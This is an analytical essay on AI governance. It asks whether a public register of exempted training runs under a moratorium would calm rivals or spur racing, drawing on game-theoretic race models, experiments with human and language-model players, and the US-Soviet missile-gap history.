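A government with a secret training run could publish the same list of exemptions as an honest one. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it requires no sacrifice. A declaration can reassure a suspicious rival only if someone can check it, or if making a false one would hurt the government more than it helped.

Inspectors can check the stated size of a listed run against the chip logs and the power supply. An unlisted run gives them no stated size to check, so the consequences of lying matter more for those runs.

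Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study these costs in a related setting. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelming power gained through AI to end their independence. In their games, state A is about to gain such power and is either restrained or aggressive, but only A knows which. A sends a costly signal, and state B then decides whether to attack before A gains the power. If B does not attack, A gains the power and chooses whether to exploit it.

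Sending a signal can leave A worse off in four ways. The last column below shows how each would apply to a register, which Patell and Guest do not discuss.

| Cost | When A pays | Does it restrain an aggressive A? | What it could be in a register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if A breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain | Public disgrace when someone finds a run that breaks the rules |
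| Sunk cost | Now, whatever A does later | No | Trade secrets that an entry gives away |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | No | The work and the further leaks involved in regular updates |
| Reducible cost | Now, but A recovers it by keeping its promise | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain | Nothing, unless the developer also pays a deposit |

Sunk costs fail to reassure rivals because an aggressive state is willing to pay them too. It has even more to gain than a restrained state from avoiding an attack, since it plans to exploit its lead afterwards, and paying does not reduce its temptation to do so. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

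An entry in a register can hurt the company that discloses it without being a sign of the government's sincerity. A company that publishes the size and hardware of its drug-design run gives useful information to its competitors. But a government planning a covert run might accept that harm to the company if the entry made the government's rivals relax.

Publication is best suited to tying a government's hands, by penalizing it for breaking its promise. A false public entry embarrasses a government in front of voters, allies and the press, rather than only the few officials who would see a false statement to a confidential secretariat. In the game, a large enough penalty stops both types of state from exploiting the lead. B can then relax because neither type would gain by breaking the promise, though B usually does not learn which type A is. The signal would separate the types only if an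 aggressive A preferred fighting early to leaving its lead unused, and if the penalty were at least A's gain from domination plus the losses from the war.

Patell and Guest doubt that disgrace alone ever does that much harm. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the deception worked, and a state that dominated the world would have little reason to care what other states thought. Governments also change, so a restrained A could turn aggressive before it gained the lead. Suppose B would lose 20 by attacking early and 100 under domination by A. B would then attack if it thought the chance of such a turn was more than 20%.

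A promise to obey a training cap should be easier to make believable, because one oversized run is normally worth less than world domination and inspectors might stop it before it finishes. A smaller penalty would therefore be enough to deter cheating, and publicity could supply some of it. But if a government believed a single covert run could produce superintelligence, publicity would be too weak, as it is in Patell and Guest's game. In either case, the government faces no disgrace until somebody finds the run.

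A deposit would be a stronger commitment. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. On a smaller scale, a developer granted an exemption might have to deposit money or chips before the training run and get them back after inspectors confirmed that the run had stayed within the exemption's terms. A deposit would work equally well if the register of exemptions were confidential.

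Patell and Guest also warn that a signal of restraint can alarm the people it is meant to calm. If the Pentagon announced new oversight for AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close. Rivals could read an exemption for an unusual kind of model the same way.

### Whether the leaks can stay small

Daley argues that advances in AI will make the trade-off worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold and let a joint secretariat check the records. A series of harmless-looking records could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine the records with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. A government supplying the records would also have to consider what future AI systems might infer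 from those its rival had kept for years.

He expects a feedback loop to follow:

1. A government afraid of these inferences hands over less data.
2. Its rival becomes less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use the doubt to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof needs more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid.

Better analysis can speed up the exposure of secrets, because the software that finds a hidden training run in the data can find secrets there too. In Coe and Vaynman's model, it would raise both the chance of catching a cheat and the value of the leaks. Daley also stresses that science cannot determine how much proof is enough. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty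 they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

A public register would be especially exposed to this problem because nobody can recall a published entry, whereas a secretariat can delete confidential records or limit who analyses them. A nervous government would probably respond by writing vaguer entries, which would give a suspicious rival less information.

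Daley's remedy is filterability, meaning monitoring that separates information about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what information leaves the site. The missile scanner did something similar. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that filterability can work across a whole agreement against a determined state. The loop he describes is also untested. Iraq resembles it, since obstruction raised doubts that led to demands for more access. The talks on intermediate-range missiles instead led to narrower inspections that both sides accepted.

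Katzke and Futerman (2024) are much more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*, at least about agreements not to build superintelligence. They accept that controls on AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. But a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, so confirming their existence would reveal nothing new. States could protect most of their other secrets by keeping these training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman think any remaining leaks are worth accepting because a race could end in war, loss of control over the AI, or a handful of people taking power.

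They also think verification can work even if it is far from perfect, because neither side really wants to cheat. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, and on these numbers it needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will.

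That result depends heavily on setting the value of racing alone at 2. If it were 8, a state would need to be 33% confident that its rival would hold back, and at 9.5 it would need to be 67% confident. Above 10, racing would be the better choice even if the rival were certain to hold back, and only the threat of getting caught could prevent it. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect the winner of a race to lose control of its AI or its political system. Daley's argument needs a similar assumption, that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the leading country does expect that, he thinks it has no incentive to accept monitoring. The US Treasury Secretary wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and so seems likely to value winning at more than 2.

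If both governments want restraint, the disagreement is mainly about whether large training runs can be kept apart from everything else. Separate buildings would protect military secrets quite well, and on that point Katzke and Futerman have the better argument. But a company designing medicines has few military secrets. Its competitors want to know its methods, costs and schedule, and moving the chips to another building does not hide these if the register publishes the run's size and dates. So Daley's worry applies more to a detailed public register of exemptions than to the inspection of a few enormous sites.

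Daley's argument also gets stronger over time. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that control becomes harder if developers can spread a training run across many sites, or if better algorithms make the necessary runs much smaller. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. If that continued for six years, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take only about 7×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is below the ceiling in their draft treaty. Inspectors would then have to look inside thousands of ordinary data centres, where the forbidden work and the secrets would be on the same machines.

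## Models and experiments on races in which rivals can see each other

A rival that reads a register of exemptions may learn how far ahead or behind it is. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of how competitors might then decide how much safety to give up for speed. In 2026 researchers also reported on races between paid volunteers and between AI systems.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) contains the best-known result. It concludes that the more teams know about one another's capabilities, and even about their own, the greater the danger. The paper's formulas support a narrower claim, because openness makes a disaster less likely in some of the races they cover.

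### When the better performer always wins

In the 2013 model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

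Taking full precautions sets a team back by one unit of capability, and µ is measured in the same units. If µ is 3, the gap between two teams is often too large for the weaker one to close by dropping every precaution. If µ is 1, a team that takes no precautions can overtake almost any rival.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own; only their own (private information); or everyone's (public information). Information counts as public here if the rivals have it, even if nobody else does. Under the November 2025 draft treaty, the US and Chinese governments would both read the files on declared runs, so they would have public information about those runs even without a published register. Competing companies would not have that information, and publication could move them from private to public information.

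Take two teams with public information. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses a safety level s. The laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader is secure as long as overtaking pays no better than losing, which allows it a safety level of up to

s = Δ / e

With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.11, which means an 89% chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.56 and the chance of disaster falls to 44%. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the leader can take every precaution.

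With private information, a team cannot react to a gap it cannot see. The more capable team still wins, so a team with capability x expects to win with probability x/µ. Suppose safety rises with capability at a rate c, so that s = cx. If the team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it can beat rivals up to ε/(1 − c) more capable than itself. Each of those extra wins is worth e × s more than losing, but the cut costs ε in every race the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when e × s/(1 − c) = x, which gives

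s = x / (1 + e)

up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble, because they will win only against another weak team, and strong teams can be careful.

Two examples, again with an enmity of 0.9, show how differently the same race can go:

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Leader's safety, private information | Leader's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
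| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

In the top row, two strong teams are nearly level. If they don't know this, the leader assumes it will probably win and takes every precaution, but it drops nearly all precautions if they do. In the bottom row, a mediocre leader worries needlessly until it sees that its rival is very weak.

Whether openness is dangerous on average depends on how common each kind of race is. For two teams, the average risk of disaster with public information is

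e/µ − e²/(3µ²)

provided µ is at least e. With private information it is (1 + e)²/(3µ²) when µ is at least 1 + e, and 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) when µ is smaller. At an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 3, these give 0.30 − 0.03 = 27% for public information and 3.61/27 = 13% for private. When µ is 1, public information gives 0.90 − 0.27 = 63% and private information 1 − 2/5.7 = 65%.

| Capabilities range from 0 to | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
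|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When capabilities range up to 3 and enmity is 0.9, a leader with public information cuts corners whenever the capability gap is below 0.9, which happens in 51% of races. A winner with private information cuts corners only if both teams' capabilities are below 1.9, which happens in 40% of races, and it usually cuts fewer corners than a leader with public information. When capabilities range only up to 1, every team with private information is weak enough to cut corners. Learning the gap makes the leader safer in about 53% of these races and more reckless in the other 47%, and the two effects almost cancel out on average.

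Complete ignorance is the safest state throughout the table, but governments that already know their own laboratories can't choose it. They can choose only between private and public information, which are equally risky at an enmity of 0.9 when µ is about 1.44. If capabilities vary more widely than that, publication raises the average risk.

The risk also depends on the number of competitors. With an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 3, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 27% to 51% when information is public and from 13% to 46% when it is private. In this model, exemptions that brought three more developers into a race between two would raise the risk more than letting the original two see each other.

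### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth almost any risk when rivals are close. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that assumption and reach a more favourable view of openness.

They consider two states racing for a powerful and dangerous technology. As before, each state has a capability x between 0 and µ, chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and performs at k = x − s. They write enmity as η. State 1's expected payoff is

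s₁ × P₁ + (1 − η) × s₂ × P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the two states' chances of winning. The better performer is now only the likelier winner:

P₁ = e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>)

(In this formula e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) The number m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 both sides have an equal chance. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

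Low decisiveness makes recklessness a poor bargain. Suppose two states know that they are exactly level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth ηs more to it than losing. The cut also costs it ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

s = 2 / (mη)

or at full safety if that is more than 1. With η = 0.9, two level states take every precaution when m is 2. Their safety level falls to 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10, and to nothing in the limit.

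Solving the same equations for states that are not level gives these chances of disaster with public information and an enmity of 0.9:

| Known gap in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Leader certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 77% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% | 44% |

When luck matters a lot, finding out that a rival is close does limited harm, because neither state can buy much of an advantage by cutting corners. When the leader is certain to win, the same discovery is disastrous. (With a gap of 0.5, the risk is higher at m = 10 than in the limit because the laggard, which takes few precautions, sometimes wins.)

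States with private information respond less to changes in decisiveness (m). The danger in this case comes mainly from weak states that gamble, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that as m falls from a high level, these states become careful more slowly than close rivals who can see each other. So even where public information is riskier at high decisiveness, it becomes safer than private information at lower levels. In their simulation with η = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, private information is riskier below m = 6 and public information is riskier above it.

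The figure of 6 should not be carried over to AI. At a µ of 1.44, private and public information are almost tied when the leader is certain to win, and a wider or narrower spread of capabilities could change where the switch occurs. The 2023 preprint also gives a condition that would put the tie at a µ of 2.84, but it has a cube where the algebra gives a square. Even the corrected condition applies only when µ is at least 1.9.

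Nobody has measured m for AI, but the development of the atomic bomb may show how it could change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a rise in decisiveness, because money and effort now led more reliably to success.

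Decisiveness could be high or low in an exempted AI run. If a developer only makes a known kind of model larger, it can predict fairly well how much the extra computation will help, so decisiveness is probably high and showing rivals a narrow lead is risky. If it is trying an unfamiliar method, the outcome depends more on luck and publication looks safer. But competitors would also most like to copy the unfamiliar method, and this model of the race doesn't include copying.

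Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of information with the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, when the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet force, and with the American reaction to Sputnik. They chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases do not test it.

In another version of the model, the losing state can also cause a disaster, for instance by running its own dangerous tests. This raises the risk under all three assumptions about what states know, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. If winner and loser affect the risk equally, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows any capability, states choose safety levels 45% lower than when only the winner affects it (unless they would otherwise have taken every precaution). A moratorium with several exempted developers could have this problem whether or not the exemptions were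 public.

In a plain-language summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommend openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs. The advice is hard to apply to a register because governments would have to judge how decisive the race was while it was still going on. If they wrongly judged it uncertain, they could not take back the published entries.

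### When a rival's progress stays hidden for a while

In both of those models, competitors choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race of this kind between two profit-seeking firms. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development so that safety research could catch up.

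At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

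The firms can race at full speed, or both can move at a slower speed, g. If each can see the other's progress immediately, the threat of a race can keep both at speed g, because a firm that accelerates knows its rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L. A firm's new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only when the firm releases it. A firm that cheats can therefore run at full speed for a time L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but the firm that cheated keeps a lead of L × (1 − g).

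Invented numbers show how much the lag matters. Suppose that:

- each firm discounts future profits at 30% a year;
- developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%;
- safety research advances at half of full speed;
- a disaster strikes at a rate of 8% a year whenever capability is above the safe level.

If a firm keeps to the slower speed forever, its profits from the day when the hidden work would reach the market are worth 4.0 years of its current profit. If it cheats, they are worth 3.6 years of current profit if the rival notices immediately and 4.3 if it never does. The firm breaks even if the rival takes about three and a half years to notice. The two firms can keep to the slower speed if the lag is shorter than that, but each would gain by cheating if it is longer.

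The longest lag at which the firms can sustain restraint rises with the danger, from about ten and a half months at a disaster rate of 6% a year to about six years at 9%. Below 5%, the firms prefer to race however well they can see each other. At 10% or more, they can sustain restraint however long the lag, because racing alone is too dangerous to be worth the lead. Faster disclosure therefore makes a difference only at rates between 5% and 10%.

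In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. It would earn 4.0 years of profit if both firms paced themselves and 3.6 if both raced, so it wants to make restraint possible. It has to commit in advance, because a firm that had already decided to cheat would want secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, work inside the firm and track its unreleased models. But one firm's openness would not be enough, because its rival could still cheat unseen.

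This is the best theoretical argument for reassurance through disclosure, but it supports inspection more than publication. The rival needs to find out quickly that the other firm is moving too fast, and an evaluator could tell it in confidence. A register of permitted runs would not reveal a covert run any sooner. It might help in one situation, when a company learns that a competitor is training a large model and could mistake an exempted run for cheating. Checking the register could then prevent a needless race, but only if the entry appeared before the run finished.

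Even with no lag, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If each expects the other to race, both will, although both would earn more if they slowed down together. In this model, disclosure makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

Faster detection can make restraint harder to begin, but slow detection can also prevent it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models firms that can stop developing but can never restart. The danger comes from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If these delays are long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither can expect the other to notice its stop in time.

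If firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, each is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. The strength of that temptation depends on trust, meaning how likely a firm thinks it is that its rival is rational and not a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. When it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels, Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged". With a moderate improvement in transparency, a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. Only a larger improvement restores it.

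This bears more on how a moratorium begins than on a register of exemptions, but something similar could happen when exemptions expire. If two developers had to end their permitted runs on the same day, each might keep going until the register showed that the other had stopped.

### Races between people

Formal models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

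Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize.

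Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. The temptation to race was strong in every group, but mutual racing left both players much worse off only in the two higher-risk groups.

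From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe on average 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the other results.

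The clearest of the other patterns they looked for was copying. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind went with higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment is better evidence that people copy their rivals than that falling behind makes them reckless.

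Copying is relevant to claims about rivals matching each other, but the experiment cannot show whether seeing their opponents made participants safer or more reckless. Both players always saw the other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position, and the researchers varied only the maximum risk. Players who could not see their opponents might have assumed the worst and chosen Unsafe more often, or they might have had less to imitate. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as a way to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, which is reasonable to try, but they did not test it.

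A suitable test would be inexpensive. Researchers could run the same race with three groups, one that saw nothing about the opponent, one that saw only the opponent's position, and one that saw everything. To imitate a register more closely, they could limit players to Safe choices, let an official permit an occasional Unsafe one, and announce the permits in only half of the races. If players asked for more permits in the races with announcements, publication would be the likely cause.

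Copying might also work differently with a register of exemptions. In the experiment, players could also see and copy their opponents' Safe choices, whereas a register mostly shows when a rival got permission to go further. Readers can infer the rival's restraint only if the list is shorter than they expected.

### Races between AI systems

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. They compared 60 player records for each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

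The models also differed in which features of the race best predicted their choices. In a statistical analysis, the opponent's last choice carried about 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's choices were predicted far better by its position in the race. A government that used language models to simulate a rival's reaction to a published exemption could get very different answers depending on which model it chose.

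It is also doubtful that every model understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices could also change when the researchers retold the same game as a different story or replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with letters.

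Pham and colleagues did not vary visibility either. The models chose secretly in each round, but all of them saw the state of the race and the previous round's choices. Both experiments therefore measured behaviour in open races, without hidden races for comparison.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares openness with secrecy in a different setting, real innovation competitions, some of which hid entries at first and opened them later. It reports that disclosure can speed up record-breaking, because competitors who cannot see the best existing solution have to refine their own weaker ones or attempt a larger leap. This supports the fear that publication accelerates progress, but only if the register reveals something competitors can build on. A description of a run's method or data might give away the solution, but its size and dates do not.

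### What a moratorium would change

In the race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Fudenberg and their colleagues, nobody needs permission to compete. Under a moratorium with exemptions, a rival that discovered the gap was narrow could not simply drop its precautions on a permitted run, because the November 2025 draft would require both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve the run. The danger would then be that the rival might train covertly or prepare to leave the agreement, for example by buying chips and hiring researchers.

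In the two models that compare private with public information, public information means that rivals know each other's true capability. A register would show only exempted runs, from which readers could infer a rival's minimum capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying for later work. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh include one doubt about a rival's intentions, which is whether it is a fanatic who will never stop. A new exemption could raise a broader doubt about what a state would do with its lead, which is the subject of Patell and Guest's signalling game.

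These models also fix the set of competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most countries never started a nuclear weapons programme, and suggest a model in which states can decide to stay out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines an earlier decision, whether self-interest could lead countries to choose a moratorium on superintelligence. If exemptions were published, a country that had been content to stay out might read the list and apply for one.

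In these models, a competitor that sees a lead can work faster or take more risks. Under a moratorium, it could also ask for a matching exemption, and this is the models' largest omission. Suppose an American company received an exemption for a training run, and China asked for the same exemption and got it. China would have less reason to train in secret, since it could catch up legally. But the two countries would also be closer together in the race, and both would know it. If the race was highly decisive, the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues imply that competitors would be most tempted to cut corners in this situation.

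## US and Soviet missiles: hidden numbers and exchanged numbers

The race models compare rivals who know each other's strength with rivals who don't. The United States has been in both situations, first with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers for intercontinental missiles, though American intelligence had forecast between 140 and 200. Fifty years later, American and Russian officials were sending each other lists of their missiles twice a year and inspecting each other's bases.

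### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts could follow the missile tests by radar and spy plane, so they knew the missile worked, but they knew almost nothing about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them.

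In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He was bluffing, but according to Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA paper that June accepted his claim as fact.

The table below compares the forecasts that American intelligence agreed on in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established. The American figures come from *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961, so those for 1962 and 1963 are plans.

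| Middle of the year | Agreed US forecast of Soviet launchers | US Air Force forecast | Actual Soviet launchers | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | – |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 42 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 126 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 363 |

The missile gap in 1961 was about ten to one in America's favour, not counting another 80 American missiles on submarines.

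Soviet secrecy made the error possible. By April 1960 an American working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. Analysts decided that this did not rule out other sites, which was reasonable because spy planes had photographed only part of the country. To rule them out, they would have needed photographs of everywhere the missiles might be.

But secrecy does not explain why people with the same evidence disagreed so much. In another estimate in 1960, the US Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force, which would get much of the money for a response, expected about 200. British analysts made better forecasts from much the same raw intelligence. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* describes a recording in which Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, calls the gap a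 myth created by emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon.

Visible Soviet success, as well as secrecy, seems to have contributed to the American build-up. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the surge of Soviet rocket launches from the summer of 1957 and to public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. The most exaggerated estimate, which allowed for 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1960 or mid-1961, came in December 1957, two months after Sputnik. Bird and Bird also say the Soviet launches prompted Washington to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programmes at once.

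Sputnik probably started the American build-up, and Soviet secrecy then made it hard to argue that the response was too large. The Soviets had publicised their most impressive achievement but hidden how few missiles they had, which would have reassured Americans. A register of AI training exemptions could be similarly one-sided if it listed a country's largest training runs but omitted the runs it had given up.

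An honest Soviet declaration might not have helped much. If Khrushchev had announced that he had four launchers, American analysts could not have verified the number, and he would have been admitting weakness to a stronger enemy. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off.

The American public and most of Congress knew even less than the analysts did. Bird and Bird show that spy planes never covered most of the areas where the Soviets might have put missiles. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* therefore gives the planes' photographs too much credit when it says they had disproved the gap. It adds that Eisenhower's administration could not announce this finding without revealing its spying. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told senators in January 1960 that the Soviet programme was orderly and not a crash effort, but they were sceptical.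 His forecast was far too high, so we cannot tell from this episode whether the truth would have calmed them.

### Why the build-up continued

In August 1960, the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined. A year later, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers and projected little growth in the next few months. Only the Air Force disagreed, estimating about 50.

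In the same month as this news, McNamara proposed increasing the number of American long-range missiles, on land and at sea, from 122 to 1,887 by 1967. His memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 to 50 launchers, an overestimate, but still far too few to explain the plan. If ignorance had been driving the build-up, the news should have slowed it sharply.

McNamara was planning for the force the Soviets might have six years later, and satellites could only correct his estimate of their current one. He wanted enough missiles to survive a surprise attack and then destroy Soviet cities, bomber bases and missile sites. His list for 1967 had between 1,350 and 2,200 targets, including 400 to 1,100 hardened missile sites, although he acknowledged that there was no evidence the Soviets were hardening any.

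McNamara was also resisting Air Force and Navy proposals for a much larger force, totaling 3,569 missiles. He objected that the extra forces would cost $10 billion and destroy few additional targets. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race.

Most of the Kennedy advisers who reviewed McNamara's plan thought even that exceeded military needs, especially in light of the new intelligence, according to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961). But the government had already ordered 600 Minuteman missiles, and many Americans believed that security required ever more of them. The budget director, Gordon, suggested only in December 1963, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, that Congress and the public might now accept a slower build-up. By his figures, going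 from 950 Minutemen to 1,400 would raise the expected destruction of Soviet industry only from 82% to 90%.

A planning document held by the National Security Archive shows the US force levelling off by 1968 at 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles, or 1,710 in all. That was about 9% below McNamara's 1961 plan but less than half of what the services wanted. Better information may have helped McNamara limit the build-up, but it did not reverse it. His written case relied more on diminishing returns than on the number of Soviet launchers.

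The Soviet force grew too. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara forecast 600 to 700 Soviet launchers for the 1968 fiscal year. The Soviets might have built them even without the very visible American build-up, which Kennedy's advisers had worried would provoke a response. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers and were waiting for a less cumbersome missile.

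### What the two sides declared

In 1991 the two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which replaced much of the guesswork with declarations. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. Both sides had met these limits by 2018.

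Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other a database of their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, listed by base. Every missile had its own identification number. Between exchanges, each government notified the other of missile launches and of changes such as moving a missile to another base. The treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications over about a decade, or several notifications a day.

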